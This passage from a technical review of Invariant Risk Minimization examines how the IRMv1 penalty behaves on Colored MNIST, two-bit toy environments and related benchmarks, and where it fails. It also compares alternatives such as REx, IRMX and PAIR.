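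Choe and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 gives more weight to whichever feature varies less. Around 50%, it may have discarded both features or relied on them equally, in which case their effects at test would cancel. The experiment suggests that IRMv1 can tolerate small violations of invariance. But the method has no built-in information that shape defines a digit, so it uses color if color is the more stable feature in training.

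### When the digit is the better clue

ERM can fail even if color is the weaker feature. Choe and colleagues raised β to 0.45 and 0.35 in training, so that color was right only 60% of the time on average, while the digit was right 75% of the time. With unlimited data, ERM would now follow the digit whenever the two disagreed and score 75% at test. Instead it scored 61.6%, while IRMv1 and the grayscale model both scored 71.6%. ERM's training accuracy was 81.5%, which suggests that it had memorized part of the noise, since no rule could exceed 75% on new images from these environments. The IRMv1 penalty helped here with the same finite-data failure as in the example of the cow on the beach.

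The penalty did not help when Choe and colleagues removed the label noise and returned β to 0.2 and 0.1. ERM reached 92.7% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 91.0%, even though IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps instead of 500. Both were below the grayscale model's 97.9%, so color still reduced accuracy. Choe and colleagues suggest that the variation in color was too small compared with the strong link between digit and label. Another reason may be that the logistic loss and its derivative approach zero as a network fits every training label with confidence. The penalty is then small in both environments whether or not the network uses color.

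### More environments and more classes

Choe and colleagues also divided the same 50,000 training images into more environments, with β spread between 0.1 and 0.3. IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. Adding environments did not help, which is unsurprising here because two are enough to reveal the only unstable feature, and ten leave just 5,000 images in each.

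IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 62.0% with five classes and five colors, and to 58.6% with ten of each. The grayscale model stayed near 72% throughout. ERM did much worse than IRMv1 on the larger versions, scoring 41.0% and 39.2%. Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty, which in their version has one derivative for each class, may not weight these derivatives properly.

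### A version with punctuation

For a test on text, Choe and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences labeled positive or negative. They flipped a quarter of the labels and replaced each sentence's final punctuation. In training, a period usually marked a positive label and an exclamation mark a negative one, with the same values of β as in Colored MNIST. The model averaged each sentence's word vectors and passed the result to a small network.

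| Model | New sentences, β = 0.2 | New sentences, β = 0.1 | New sentences, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| ERM without the added punctuation | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

IRMv1 almost matched the model without the misleading punctuation, but this was a modest target. Averaging word vectors discards word order, and Choe and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 80% on clean labels for models that do this. With a quarter of the labels flipped, that accuracy falls to 65%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 52.2% in the reversed environment. The three test sets are also small, sharing 873 sentences.

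The tuning has the same flaw as in the original experiment. Choe and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the three test sets, including the reversed one. The text version shows that some setting of IRMv1 can suppress the influence of a misleading punctuation mark, but not that a user could find that setting without data from the reversed environment.

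### Testing on more than one value of β

A single test environment can give a misleading ranking of methods. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared IRMv1, *Fishr*'s method and IRM-Game at 19 values of β, from 0.05 to 0.95. IRM-Game trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. It was best and IRMv1 worst at the usual β = 0.9, but the order reversed below β = 0.4.

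Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Let a be a predictor's accuracy on images whose color matches the label, and b its accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy in an environment is then

(1 − β)·a + β·b

This is a straight line in β, and it is flat only if a = b. A predictor that reverses the color has a = 0 and b = 1, so it would score 90% in the standard test environment, although it depends on color as much as a pure color rule does. A high score at β = 0.9 can therefore come from using the color in reverse rather than ignoring it.

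Zhang and colleagues report the average accuracy over the 19 environments and the gap between the best and the worst. The average equals the accuracy when color is random, and the gap measures the steepness of the line relating accuracy to β. ERM had an average of 49.2% and a gap of 90.7 points, almost exactly what a rule that used only color would produce. With the original training procedure, IRMv1 had a gap of 3.4 points and IRM-Game had one of 8.8. IRM-Game's accuracy rose relative to IRMv1's as β increased, so its steeper line must have sloped upwards, which means that it tended to predict the opposite of what color indicated in training.

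Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, had also tested on new images at both the training values of β and 0.9. They report that IRMv1's out-of-distribution performance degrades severely when each training environment has too few images.

### Smaller batches

Nearly all the methods that Zhang and colleagues examined had used full-batch training, following the 2019 experiment. The researchers retrained seven of these methods with batches of 1,024 images. The table shows four of the seven, including REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, and IRMv0, a variant of IRMv1 that also trains the classifier.

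| Method | Full batch: average accuracy | Full batch: gap in points | Small batches: average accuracy | Small batches: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4% | 4.7 | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| REx | 67.4% | 3.8 | 68.4% | 1.7 |

All seven methods improved, and most of the differences between them disappeared. Some published rankings on Colored MNIST may therefore reflect how well a method performs under full-batch training rather than its ability to find invariant features. The grayscale model averaged 73.4%, several points above even the best setup.

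Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor local minima. Techniques for improving large-batch training also helped, but less. The number of updates may also matter. One pass through 50,000 images takes 49 updates with the smaller batches and one with the full batch, so the small-batch networks would train for many more steps over the same number of passes.

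Nearly all the methods lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues made the hidden layers wider than the original 390 units. That width came from a search that used the test environment, so results at that width may overstate how well the methods work.

### Other methods that could solve the task

Arjovsky and colleagues concede that methods using a different kind of invariance from IRM's, which match the distribution of features across environments separately for each label, could in principle do equally well on Colored MNIST. For each label, the mix of digit shapes is the same in every environment but the mix of colors differs, so these methods would also keep shape and discard color. They would fail if the mix of digits also varied between environments, but it does not in this task.

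The digit rule also has the same risk in every environment, because the label noise is always 25%. This suits methods that equalize risks, such as REx, which does about as well as IRMv1 in the comparison above. Results on this task can distinguish these methods from ERM, but they give little reason to prefer one invariance condition to another.

Colored MNIST also favors IRM in other ways. Its designers knew which feature was stable and supplied the division into environments. The task has two training environments and only one unstable feature, so it meets Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for linear mixtures of features. The two labels are about equally common overall, as are the two colors. When Zhang and colleagues made the classes, digits or colors unbalanced in the training environments, invariant prediction became less accurate.

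## Predictors that pass the penalty without being invariant

To compare IRM's constraint with IRMv1's penalty, consider what happens to the risk when a predictor's output changes slightly. Replace f with f + ε·h(f), where ε is a small number and h is some function. Under the halved square loss, the risk in environment e then changes at the rate

E^e[(f − Y)·h(f)]

If f is an invariant predictor, no function of its output can lower the risk in any environment, so this average is zero for every h. One possible h equals 1 at a single output t and 0 everywhere else. For that h, a zero average means that the cases with output t have a mean target of exactly t. IRMv1's penalty uses only h(f) = f, which scales all the outputs by the same factor. It is zero when

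E^e[f²] = E^e[f·Y]

in every training environment. This is one equation per environment, however many different outputs f has.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* arrives at the same equation and explains how averaging weakens the condition. The exact condition requires the mean target at output t to equal t. Since t is the same in every environment, the means must also equal each other. The averaged condition requires E^e[f·Y] to equal E^e[f²], which can differ between environments, so no quantity has to agree across them. The paper concludes that restricting the classifier leaves no meaningful form of invariance, which is too strong as a general claim. In Example 1, where X1 causes Y and X2 is a noisy copy of Y, two environments were enough for the penalty to single out the same linear predictors as the exact constraint.

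However, the averaging lets errors cancel, so a predictor can be too high at some outputs and too low at others and still have zero penalty. Errors at an output of zero don't contribute, because the penalty multiplies each error by the output. Suppose a feature X1 agrees with the label, which is 1 or −1, in 75% of cases in every environment. The mean label is then 0.5 if X1 = 1 and −0.5 if X1 = −1. A predictor that outputs 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second has zero penalty everywhere, although −0.5 would be better than 0 in every environment. Its risk is 0.4375, compared with 0.375 for the correct predictor 0.5·X1, so minimizing the training risk rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the training risk to rule out such predictors in general.

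A larger linear classifier wouldn't make the test stricter, because it admits the same predictors as a single multiplier, as the derivation of IRMv1 showed. The proof by Kamath and colleagues applies to any family that contains every multiple of each of its members, including the family of all functions. Scalar IRM admits every predictor that such a family admits, so it is the weakest of these tests.

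### The two-bit environments

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs to test whether minimizing the training risk always eliminates the unwanted predictors. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1, which represents the digit, has the opposite sign to Y with probability α in every environment. X2, which represents the color, has the opposite sign to Y with probability β, which varies between environments. The two inputs are independent given Y. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25.

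Consider the linear predictors f = w1·X1 + w2·X2. With these inputs, they are exactly the functions whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The average products are then E[X1·Y] = a, E[X2·Y] = b and E[X1·X2] = ab, and the squares of both inputs are always 1. The penalty is zero in an environment if

w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b·w2

Subtracting the equations for two environments with different values of b gives

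2a·w1·w2 = w2

If w2 = 0, then w1 is either 0 or a, which gives the zero predictor and a·X1. Kamath and colleagues show that these are also the only two invariant predictors in the exact sense. If w2 is not zero, then w1 = 1/(2a). Substituting this into the equation for either environment makes the terms with b cancel, which leaves

w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

Kamath and colleagues first found these extra solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them the closed form.

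The extra solutions pass in every environment because b cancels from the equation. X2's correlation with the label adds b·w2 to the right side, and its correlation with X1 adds 2ab·w1·w2 to the left side. When w1 = 1/(2a), these two terms are equal for every b.

The square root is real and nonzero only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. Since a² is the share of the label's variance that X1 explains, the spurious solutions exist only when the stable feature is highly informative. At the cutoff, both solutions coincide with the invariant predictor a·X1, and they move away from it as α falls.

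### A worked case

Let α = 0.1, and let β be 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Then a = 0.8, the invariant predictor is 0.8·X1, and the two spurious solutions are 0.625·X1 ± 0.331·X2. Of the four linear solutions, the one with the plus sign has the lowest training risk, so scalar IRM selects it. The table compares its outputs with the true mean labels when X1 = 1. For X1 = −1, all the signs are reversed.

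| Inputs | Output of 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 | Mean label, β = 0.2 | Mean label, β = 0.25 | Mean label, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

At β = 0.2, the output is 0.0098 too high when the inputs agree and 0.0903 too low when they disagree. The second error is about nine times as large, but it occurs in only 26% of cases, and the penalty multiplies it by a small output. The two contributions to the derivative are 0.74 × 0.956 × 0.0098 = 0.0069 and 0.26 × 0.294 × (−0.0903) = −0.0069, which sum to zero.

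The contributions also cancel at β = 0.9, where the outputs are badly wrong. When the inputs agree, the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the output should be 0, but it is 0.956. When they disagree, the output should be 0.976, but it is 0.294. The contributions are 0.164 and −0.164, so the problem would not show up in the penalty even if someone could compute it in the test environment.

| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, β = 0.2 | Risk, β = 0.25 | Risk, β = 0.9 |
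|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Kamath and colleagues give ERM's risk at β = 0.9 as 0.28, but the outputs they list for ERM imply 0.30.) Scalar IRM relies on X2 more than ERM does and has a higher risk in all three environments. The first three predictors always have the same sign as X1, so each predicts 90% of the labels correctly in every environment, and they differ only in their confidence.

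Adding a second function to the test would catch the spurious predictor. With h(f) = f³, the larger output gets nearly all the weight, so the errors no longer cancel, and the average at β = 0.2 is 0.0057 instead of zero. Only two linear predictors, zero and a·X1, pass both the h(f) = f and h(f) = f³ tests in any two of these environments. This is consistent with what Arjovsky and colleagues suggested, that testing against a larger family of classifiers should discard more non-invariant predictors. Adding f³ also avoids the saddle points that Arjovsky warns of in his thesis, because a weighted sum of f and f³ is linear in its weights, which makes the risk convex in them. But the output of a neural network can take any value, so no fixed number of powers would be enough, and averages of high powers are hard to estimate from samples.

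### More environments or a larger penalty

Kamath and colleagues prove that collecting more training environments cannot remove any of these solutions. For any predictor, the derivative in the penalty is a straight-line function of β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. A predictor that satisfies scalar IRM in two environments therefore satisfies it in all of them, however many are added.

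More environments can still change which solution scalar IRM selects, because they change the training risk. The spurious predictor has risk 0.085 + 0.331·β, while 0.8·X1 always has risk 0.18, so the two are equal at β = 0.288. If the training environments carry equal weight, scalar IRM selects the spurious predictor when their average β is below 0.288. Adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 therefore does not change the selection. A third environment with β = 0.5 would raise the average to 0.317, and scalar IRM would then select 0.8·X1. If the average exceeds about 0.71, it selects the other spurious solution, 0.625·X1 − 0.331·X2.

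The failure can also occur when the training environments are dissimilar. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* with β = 0.11 and β = 0.4, which average 0.255.

Tuning λ cannot help either. The spurious predictor and the invariant predictor, 0.8·X1, both have zero penalty, so their IRMv1 objectives equal their total training risks, 0.318 and 0.36, at every λ. The invariant predictor therefore never minimizes the objective. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM and puts a weight of 0.246 on X2. Kamath and colleagues computed the solution for increasing values of λ and found that it moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to scalar IRM's. Its reliance on X2 grows as λ increases, so λ = 0 generalizes best in this example.

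At α = 0.25, the value used in Colored MNIST, a² is 0.25 and there are no spurious linear solutions. Scalar IRM and exact IRM both select 0.5·X1, which has a risk of 0.375 in every environment. ERM's predictor, trained with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, has a risk of 0.985 at β = 0.9. The stable feature in the 2019 demonstration was therefore noisy enough for the penalty to work. With less label noise, the same design would have fallen in the range where the penalty can fail.

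### Why the training risk does not remove the spurious predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues expected minimizing the risk to produce a predictor that no function of its output could improve. The worked case shows where this expectation fails.

Applying a function to the spurious predictor's output could improve the predictor in both training environments, because in both of them the output 0.956 is too high and the output 0.294 is too low. Changing these outputs to 0.938 and 0.446 would lower the total training risk from 0.318 to 0.311. But the result would be ERM's predictor, for which the derivatives in the penalty are 0.0013 and −0.0013, so the penalty prevents this change if λ is large enough. The training risk also gives no reason to move towards 0.8·X1, since X2 helps to predict the label in both training environments.

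The predictor with outputs of 0.5 and 0 was different because correcting its mistake led to an invariant predictor. The training risk is a reliable safeguard only if the best predictor that satisfies the gradient condition is also invariant. In the two-bit environments, that depends on α and the average β.

### Logistic loss

The failure also occurs under logistic loss, but over a narrower range of α. Kamath and colleagues take α = 0.05, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in training. The invariant predictor is then log(0.95/0.05)·X1, or 2.944·X1. A spurious solution adds 2.040·X2 to the invariant predictor, so it outputs 4.985 when both inputs are 1 and 0.904 when only X1 is 1.

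The spurious predictor's two outputs correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.712 for a positive label. At β = 0.1, the true probabilities are 0.994 and 0.679, so the first output is too low and the second too high. At β = 0.2, they are 0.987 and 0.826, so the first is too high and the second too low. The weighted errors cancel at both values of β. The spurious predictor has a lower risk than the invariant one for β below 0.25, so scalar IRM selects it in this example. Kamath and colleagues report the same pattern for any α below 0.077, about half the cutoff for square loss.

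### What neural networks do

Kamath and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training networks on a version of Colored MNIST with α = 0.1, where β was 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 at test. They trained each method 100 times under square loss, as in their runs at α = 0.25.

With the network design from the 2019 paper, ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test risk. Choosing the network with the lowest training objective gave a test risk of about 0.5 for each method, no better than always predicting zero. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had over ERM at α = 0.25, but it was not worse than ERM, as the calculation for exact risks predicts.

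Kamath and colleagues point out that real training uses samples, that a network may not read every digit correctly, and that gradient descent may miss the best solution. A more specific reason may be that the penalty is so small. If a network reads every digit correctly, ERM's solution has a total penalty of only 0.0000035, so the spurious predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ exceeds about 1,900. The random search drew λ between 100 and 1,000,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about a third of the draws fall below that value. Sampling error also matters, because with 25,000 images per environment, each derivative has a standard error of about 0.002, which is larger than its true size of 0.0013 at ERM's solution. This makes it hard to detect from the data that ERM's solution violates the condition, so it isn't surprising that IRMv1 often behaves like ERM.

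A second network design came closer to the two-bit problem by processing the digit and color separately. One branch reduced the grayscale digit to a single number, another did the same for the color, and a small layer of eight units combined the two numbers. This design made IRMv1's disadvantage relative to ERM easier to see, and it was clearest when the researchers also made color the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. In the two-bit problem, this swap only exchanges the names of X1 and X2. For a network, it also makes the stable feature much easier to extract, which brings the network closer to the ideal case. Under logistic loss, the failure was generally less visible, but it was again more visible when color was stable.

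These results confirm that the problem extends beyond two binary inputs, but they support a weaker claim than the theory does. On this task, IRMv1 usually does no better than ERM, and it does noticeably worse only when the network can easily separate the two features.

### Replacing the condition

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes replacing the gradient condition with a requirement that E^e[f·Y] be the same in every environment. For a linear predictor in the two-bit environments, this average is a·w1 + b·w2, which is the same at two values of b only if w2 = 0. The condition is linear in the weights, so the spurious solutions disappear and minimizing the risk gives a·X1 from any starting point.

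The paper tests this condition on images of two overlaid waves, where the task is to predict an angle. The direction of the coarse wave matches the target with probability 0.75 in every environment and is random otherwise. For the fine wave, the probability is 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 at test. If the predictor is linear in the two directions, the gradient condition is the same equation as in the two-bit problem, with a = 0.75. Since a² = 0.5625 is above 1/2, spurious solutions exist. The researchers enforced both conditions with the augmented Lagrangian method they also used on Colored MNIST. IRMv1's average risk was 0.23 in training and 0.62 at test. The new condition gave 0.45 and 0.46, matching a reference model whose training data had a random fine wave.

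Such a difference may not show up in accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST with α = 0.1, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 91% and the new condition had 90%, but their logistic losses were 0.47 and 0.29. In the two-bit problem, all linear predictors with w1 > |w2| have the same accuracy, so accuracy cannot show whether one of them ignores X2. For logistic loss, α = 0.1 is outside the range in which Kamath and colleagues report spurious solutions, so IRMv1's network may have satisfied its condition only imperfectly here.

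The new condition has its own limitation, because it assumes that the label and the stable features have the same distribution in every environment. This is not true in Example 1, where E^e[f·Y] is σ²·(v1 + 2·v2) for the rule v1·X1 + v2·X2, so it is the same at both noise levels only if v1 = −2·v2. Every such rule is uncorrelated with Y, so the best one is zero. The condition would therefore rule out the causal predictor, which IRMv1 selects in the limit of large λ.

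### Keeping the penalty and adding another

Chen and colleagues keep IRMv1's penalty and add a condition. They treat the training risk and the penalty as separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In the worked case, 0.8·X1 is not Pareto optimal because the spurious predictor has the same penalty and a lower training risk, so no method of trading off these two objectives can lead to 0.8·X1.

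To fix this, they add a third objective, the variance of the risks across the training environments, taken from REx. They call the combination IRMX and prove that it recovers IRM's invariant predictors in the two-bit environments for every α between 0 and 1. For linear predictors, this follows because the risk at zero penalty is ½·(1 − a·w1 − b·w2), which is the same in two environments only if w2 = 0. Requiring equal risks is equivalent to the requirement in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that E^e[f·Y] be the same in every environment, provided that E^e[f²] = E^e[f·Y] and E^e[Y²] doesn't vary.

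Chen and colleagues justify the third objective as a form of extrapolation. The risk of a fixed predictor changes linearly with β, so its risk at β = 0.5 equals six times its risk at β = 0.25 minus five times its risk at β = 0.2. At β = 0.5, X2 gives no information about the label, and the predictor with the lowest risk is 0.8·X1. Ordinary reweighting of the training environments never produces this combination because it uses no negative weights. REx allows some negative weights and minimizes the largest weighted sum of the risks. The variance of the risks is a simpler substitute for that maximum.

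They concede that penalizing the variance of the risks would by itself resolve the two-bit failure. Equal risks require either w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/a, and the lowest-risk predictor that satisfies either condition is a·X1. They keep IRMv1's penalty for an empirical reason. When they moved the two training values of β closer together in an experiment with α = 0.25, REx's performance fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They explain that the variance loses its training signal as the environments become similar, while the penalty does not. This can't be the whole explanation, since at ERM's solution both shrink with the square of the difference in β.

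IRMX needs a weight for each of its two penalties, which makes tuning harder. Chen and colleagues therefore replace fixed weights with an optimizer called PAIR. It first trains with ERM alone, then chooses new weights for the three gradients at every step to move towards a preset balance between the objectives. At that balance, multiplying each objective by its preference value gives the same number. In most experiments, the preference values were 1 for the risk, 10 billion for IRMv1's penalty and 1 trillion for the variance, so both penalties must be almost zero to reach the balance.

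They tested the methods on Colored MNIST with α = 0.1 and training β values of 0.2 and 0.25, and averaged test accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Standard Colored MNIST | Version with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| REx (variance only) | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX with fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| IRMX with PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Model without color | 72.2% | 86.5% |
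| Best invariant predictor (theoretical) | 75% | 90% |

In the version with α = 0.1, PAIR improves on IRMv1 by about seven points, but REx alone achieves most of that gain. PAIR's 0.8-point lead over REx is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's results, and IRMX with fixed weights did worse than REx. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support for adding REx's variance term than for keeping the IRMv1 penalty.

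These accuracies also don't measure the failure that Kamath and colleagues identified, so test losses would have been more informative. If a network recognized every digit correctly, ERM's solution and scalar IRM's solution would both score 90%. The observed differences must come from images whose digits the network has trouble recognizing or from label noise that it memorized, because color can change the prediction in those cases.

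Chen and colleagues also tried a regression task in which Y = sin(X1) + 1 and X2 has no effect. The two training environments were separate clouds of points, one with low values of X2 and the other with high values. IRMv1, REx and IRMX with fixed weights all gave predictions that varied with X2, while PAIR's depended almost entirely on X1. IRMX and PAIR have the same objectives, so the optimizer evidently matters. But IRM's definition doesn't require predictions to ignore X2 here. Because the clouds barely overlap, a representation that keeps both inputs satisfies the exact constraint almost trivially, and a predictor could depend on X2 anywhere outside the clouds without violating it.

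## What a small penalty shows in practice

In practice, the IRMv1 penalty is never exactly zero. Anyone who trains with it computes the penalty from a finite sample, gets a small positive number, and has to judge whether it is small enough. In effect, they make that judgment when they choose the penalty weight λ.

### Between ERM and scalar IRM

Suppose there are three two-bit environments in which the digit X1 disagrees with the label at a rate of α = 0.25, while the color X2 disagrees at β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM, which gives 0.352·X1 + 0.495·X2 under the halved square loss. At λ = 10,000 the weight on color is about 0.003, and as λ grows further, the solution approaches scalar IRM's, 0.5·X1. If one knew the distributions exactly, a larger λ would be better here.

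Kamath and colleagues then changed the rates slightly, much as sampling error would, to (α, β) = (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). With these rates, a large λ leaves only the zero predictor.

The best multiple of X1 is now 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single multiple passes in all three. Using the color as well does not help. Any function of the two inputs has the form w0 + w1·X1 + w2·X2 + w3·X1·X2. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, the gradient condition is

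P + 2ab·Q = a·w1 + b·w2

where P is the sum of the four squared weights and Q = w0·w3 + w1·w2. The three environments give three linear equations for w1, w2, P and Q, and every solution has Q = 1.45·P. But Q can never exceed P/2, so P must be zero, and with it all the weights.

With only the first two of these environments, a nonzero linear solution remains, 0.397·X1 − 0.081·X2. Adding the third environment removes it. More environments help expose unstable features when the distributions are known, but in a finite sample each one also adds an equation that the stable feature satisfies only approximately.

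The changes in the example are realistic. An error of 0.005 in α is the standard error one gets from 7,500 examples per environment.

### Why a fixed λ is more forgiving

In the changed environments, the rule 0.5·X1 has a total penalty of 0.000051. Its total training risk is 1.126, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than the zero predictor's if λ is below about 7,300. It is also lower than that of ERM's solution if λ is above about 41. Between these values, the penalty is large enough to discourage using the color, whose variation is real, but too small to prevent using the digit, which varies only through sampling error. Bae and colleagues make the more general point that exact IRM may reject a stable feature because of sampling noise, and that IRMv1 with a fixed λ is less likely to.

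The upper limit on λ depends on the number of examples, and the lower limit depends on how much the color varies. When the true penalty of 0.5·X1 is zero, its measured penalty averages 0.1875/n in an environment with n examples. This rule has 0.125 less risk per environment than the zero predictor, so λ has to stay below roughly 0.67·n. If the three values of β were 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, λ would have to exceed about 4,000, and with 6,000 examples per environment there would be no usable range. These limits are rough for images, because a network can adjust its outputs in many more ways than a rule with two inputs.

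In 2021, Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ. The right value depends on the sampling noise, on how much the environments differ, and on how much risk the stable features save, and a user knows none of these in advance. Held-out data from the training environments are a poor guide because a predictor that uses the color does better on them. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues nevertheless used such data to choose λ in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, training on four fifths of the data and validating on the rest. They had already made much of the choice by allowing only four values, from 10,000 to 100,000. This range excluded smaller values, which give results closer to ERM and might otherwise have done better in validation.

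### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Unlimited data would remove the sampling problem, but a tiny penalty could still be misleading. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this using the Gaussian stable and unstable features from their linear analysis, but they now let the input be any one-to-one function of the features. The d unstable features have means μ_e or −μ_e, depending on the label, and all have variance 1 in the simplified theorem.

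In many dimensions, a Gaussian draw almost always lies at a distance of about √d from its mean. The construction relies on this:

- Place a ball of radius √(εd), with ε > 1, around every μ_e and −μ_e. Together the balls contain nearly all the training data.
- Inside the balls, let the representation pass on only the stable features, with zeros in place of the unstable ones.
- Outside the balls, let it pass on all the features.
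- On top, use a classifier with the correct weights for the stable features and, for the unstable ones, the weights that minimize the average training risk.

Inside the balls this is exactly the best predictor based on stable features, and outside them it is ERM's. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With d = 100 and ε = 2, this is about one input in 270,000, so a training set of 50,000 images would probably contain none.

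Only those rare inputs contribute to the gradient, which is therefore of order p, and squaring it gives a penalty of order

p²·(c·d + m)

Here c depends only on ε, and m is the average squared length of the μ_e. The penalty here uses the gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights, not just a single multiplier. Using ERM's predictor on the rare inputs lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². So for any fixed λ, the reduction in risk exceeds the penalty once d is large enough.

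Now consider a new environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d away from every μ_e and −μ_e. There the predictor matches ERM's on all but a share q of the inputs, where

q = (2E/(√π·δ))·exp(−δ²)

and E is the number of training environments. With two of them and δ = 2, q is about 2%. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor gets more than 97.5% − q of the cases wrong. This last claim needs a further assumption, that ERM's weights on the unstable features are reasonably predictive in each training environment separately.

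Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM for nonlinear features, but their theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the construction needs a function that jumps at the edge of the dense region of the data, and that it is hard to tell whether this covers real neural networks. The bound is also nearly vacuous when there are few unstable features. For example, p is 0.88 with one such feature and ε = 2.

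Still, no better penalty could remove the limit this construction shows. The predictor is almost invariant on the training distribution, so the small penalty is accurate there, but data from the training environments contain almost no information about how the predictor behaves elsewhere. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM.

### The scale and geometry of the features

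The penalty can also be small because the features themselves are small. *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) examines the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] of average products between features, which also appears in the normal equations. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, the unstable features are nonzero on only a small share p of the data, so their entries in this matrix are small. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is at least a constant times 1/p.

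Under square loss, the risk of a classifier w in environment e splits into two parts:

R^e(w) = R^e(w_e) + (w − w_e)ᵀ·E[ΦΦᵀ]·(w − w_e)

The risk in an environment is the risk of its best linear classifier w_e plus the excess risk, the amount by which refitting the classifier in that environment would reduce the risk. D_lin, the squared violation of the normal equations from which IRMv1 derives, applies the feature second-moment matrix twice, while the excess risk applies it once. D_lin therefore lies between the excess risk times the matrix's smallest eigenvalue and the excess risk times its largest. When the eigenvalues are far apart, D_lin can be small even when the excess risk is large.

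This happens in Example 1, where X1 causes Y and X2 is a noisy copy of Y. Let the features be X1 and 0.1·X2, with classifier weights (1, 0) and σ² = 10. The features' second-moment matrix has eigenvalues 10.1 and 0.109. D_lin is only 1, but refitting the classifier would lower the risk by 9.09.

IRMv1 has a single output f, so the matrix is the number E[f²]. Under square loss, the penalty is 4·E[f²] times the excess risk, so small outputs make the penalty small. For example, the rule 0.01·X1 has a total penalty of only 0.196 in the two environments of Example 1, although multiplying the rule by 100 would cut the total risk by 29.4.

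Khezeli and colleagues propose penalizing the excess risk itself, which is in the same units as the training risk. Their method, IRMv2, refits one shared classifier to the pooled data at every step instead of fixing it at 1.0. But if the features are X1 and c·X2, refitting can undo any nonzero c. The excess risk of the weights (1, 0) is therefore 9.09 at every c except zero, where it drops to zero, so its gradient doesn't push c toward zero. This doesn't happen with a single feature, because the classifier can only rescale it.

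They also suggest a rule for IRMv1's penalty weight, with a separate value for each environment that changes during training:

λ_e = 1/(λ0 + smallest eigenvalue of E[ΦΦᵀ])

The rule corrects for scale, but it doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. The user still picks λ0, which caps the weight at 1/λ0. At ERM's solution in Example 1, the rule gives weights of at most 0.051 and 0.026, so the weighted penalty adds less than 0.03 to ERM's total risk of 1.875. The causal predictor's risk is 30, so the IRMv1 objective would still be lower at ERM's solution.

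Khezeli and colleagues compared several methods on three small linear test problems. Most of the methods succeeded on the regression problem. Only IRMv2 did better than guessing on a classification problem modeled on cows and camels, and only IRMv1 did on the third problem.

### Memorized labels

A large network can reduce the penalty to zero more simply, by memorizing its training labels. Lin and colleagues prove that every network with zero training loss is a solution of both IRM and IRMv1. Because the loss is never negative, a classifier with zero risk in every environment is optimal in each one, and the gradient of its risk is zero. This holds whether the network relies on the digit, the color, or accidental details of individual images.

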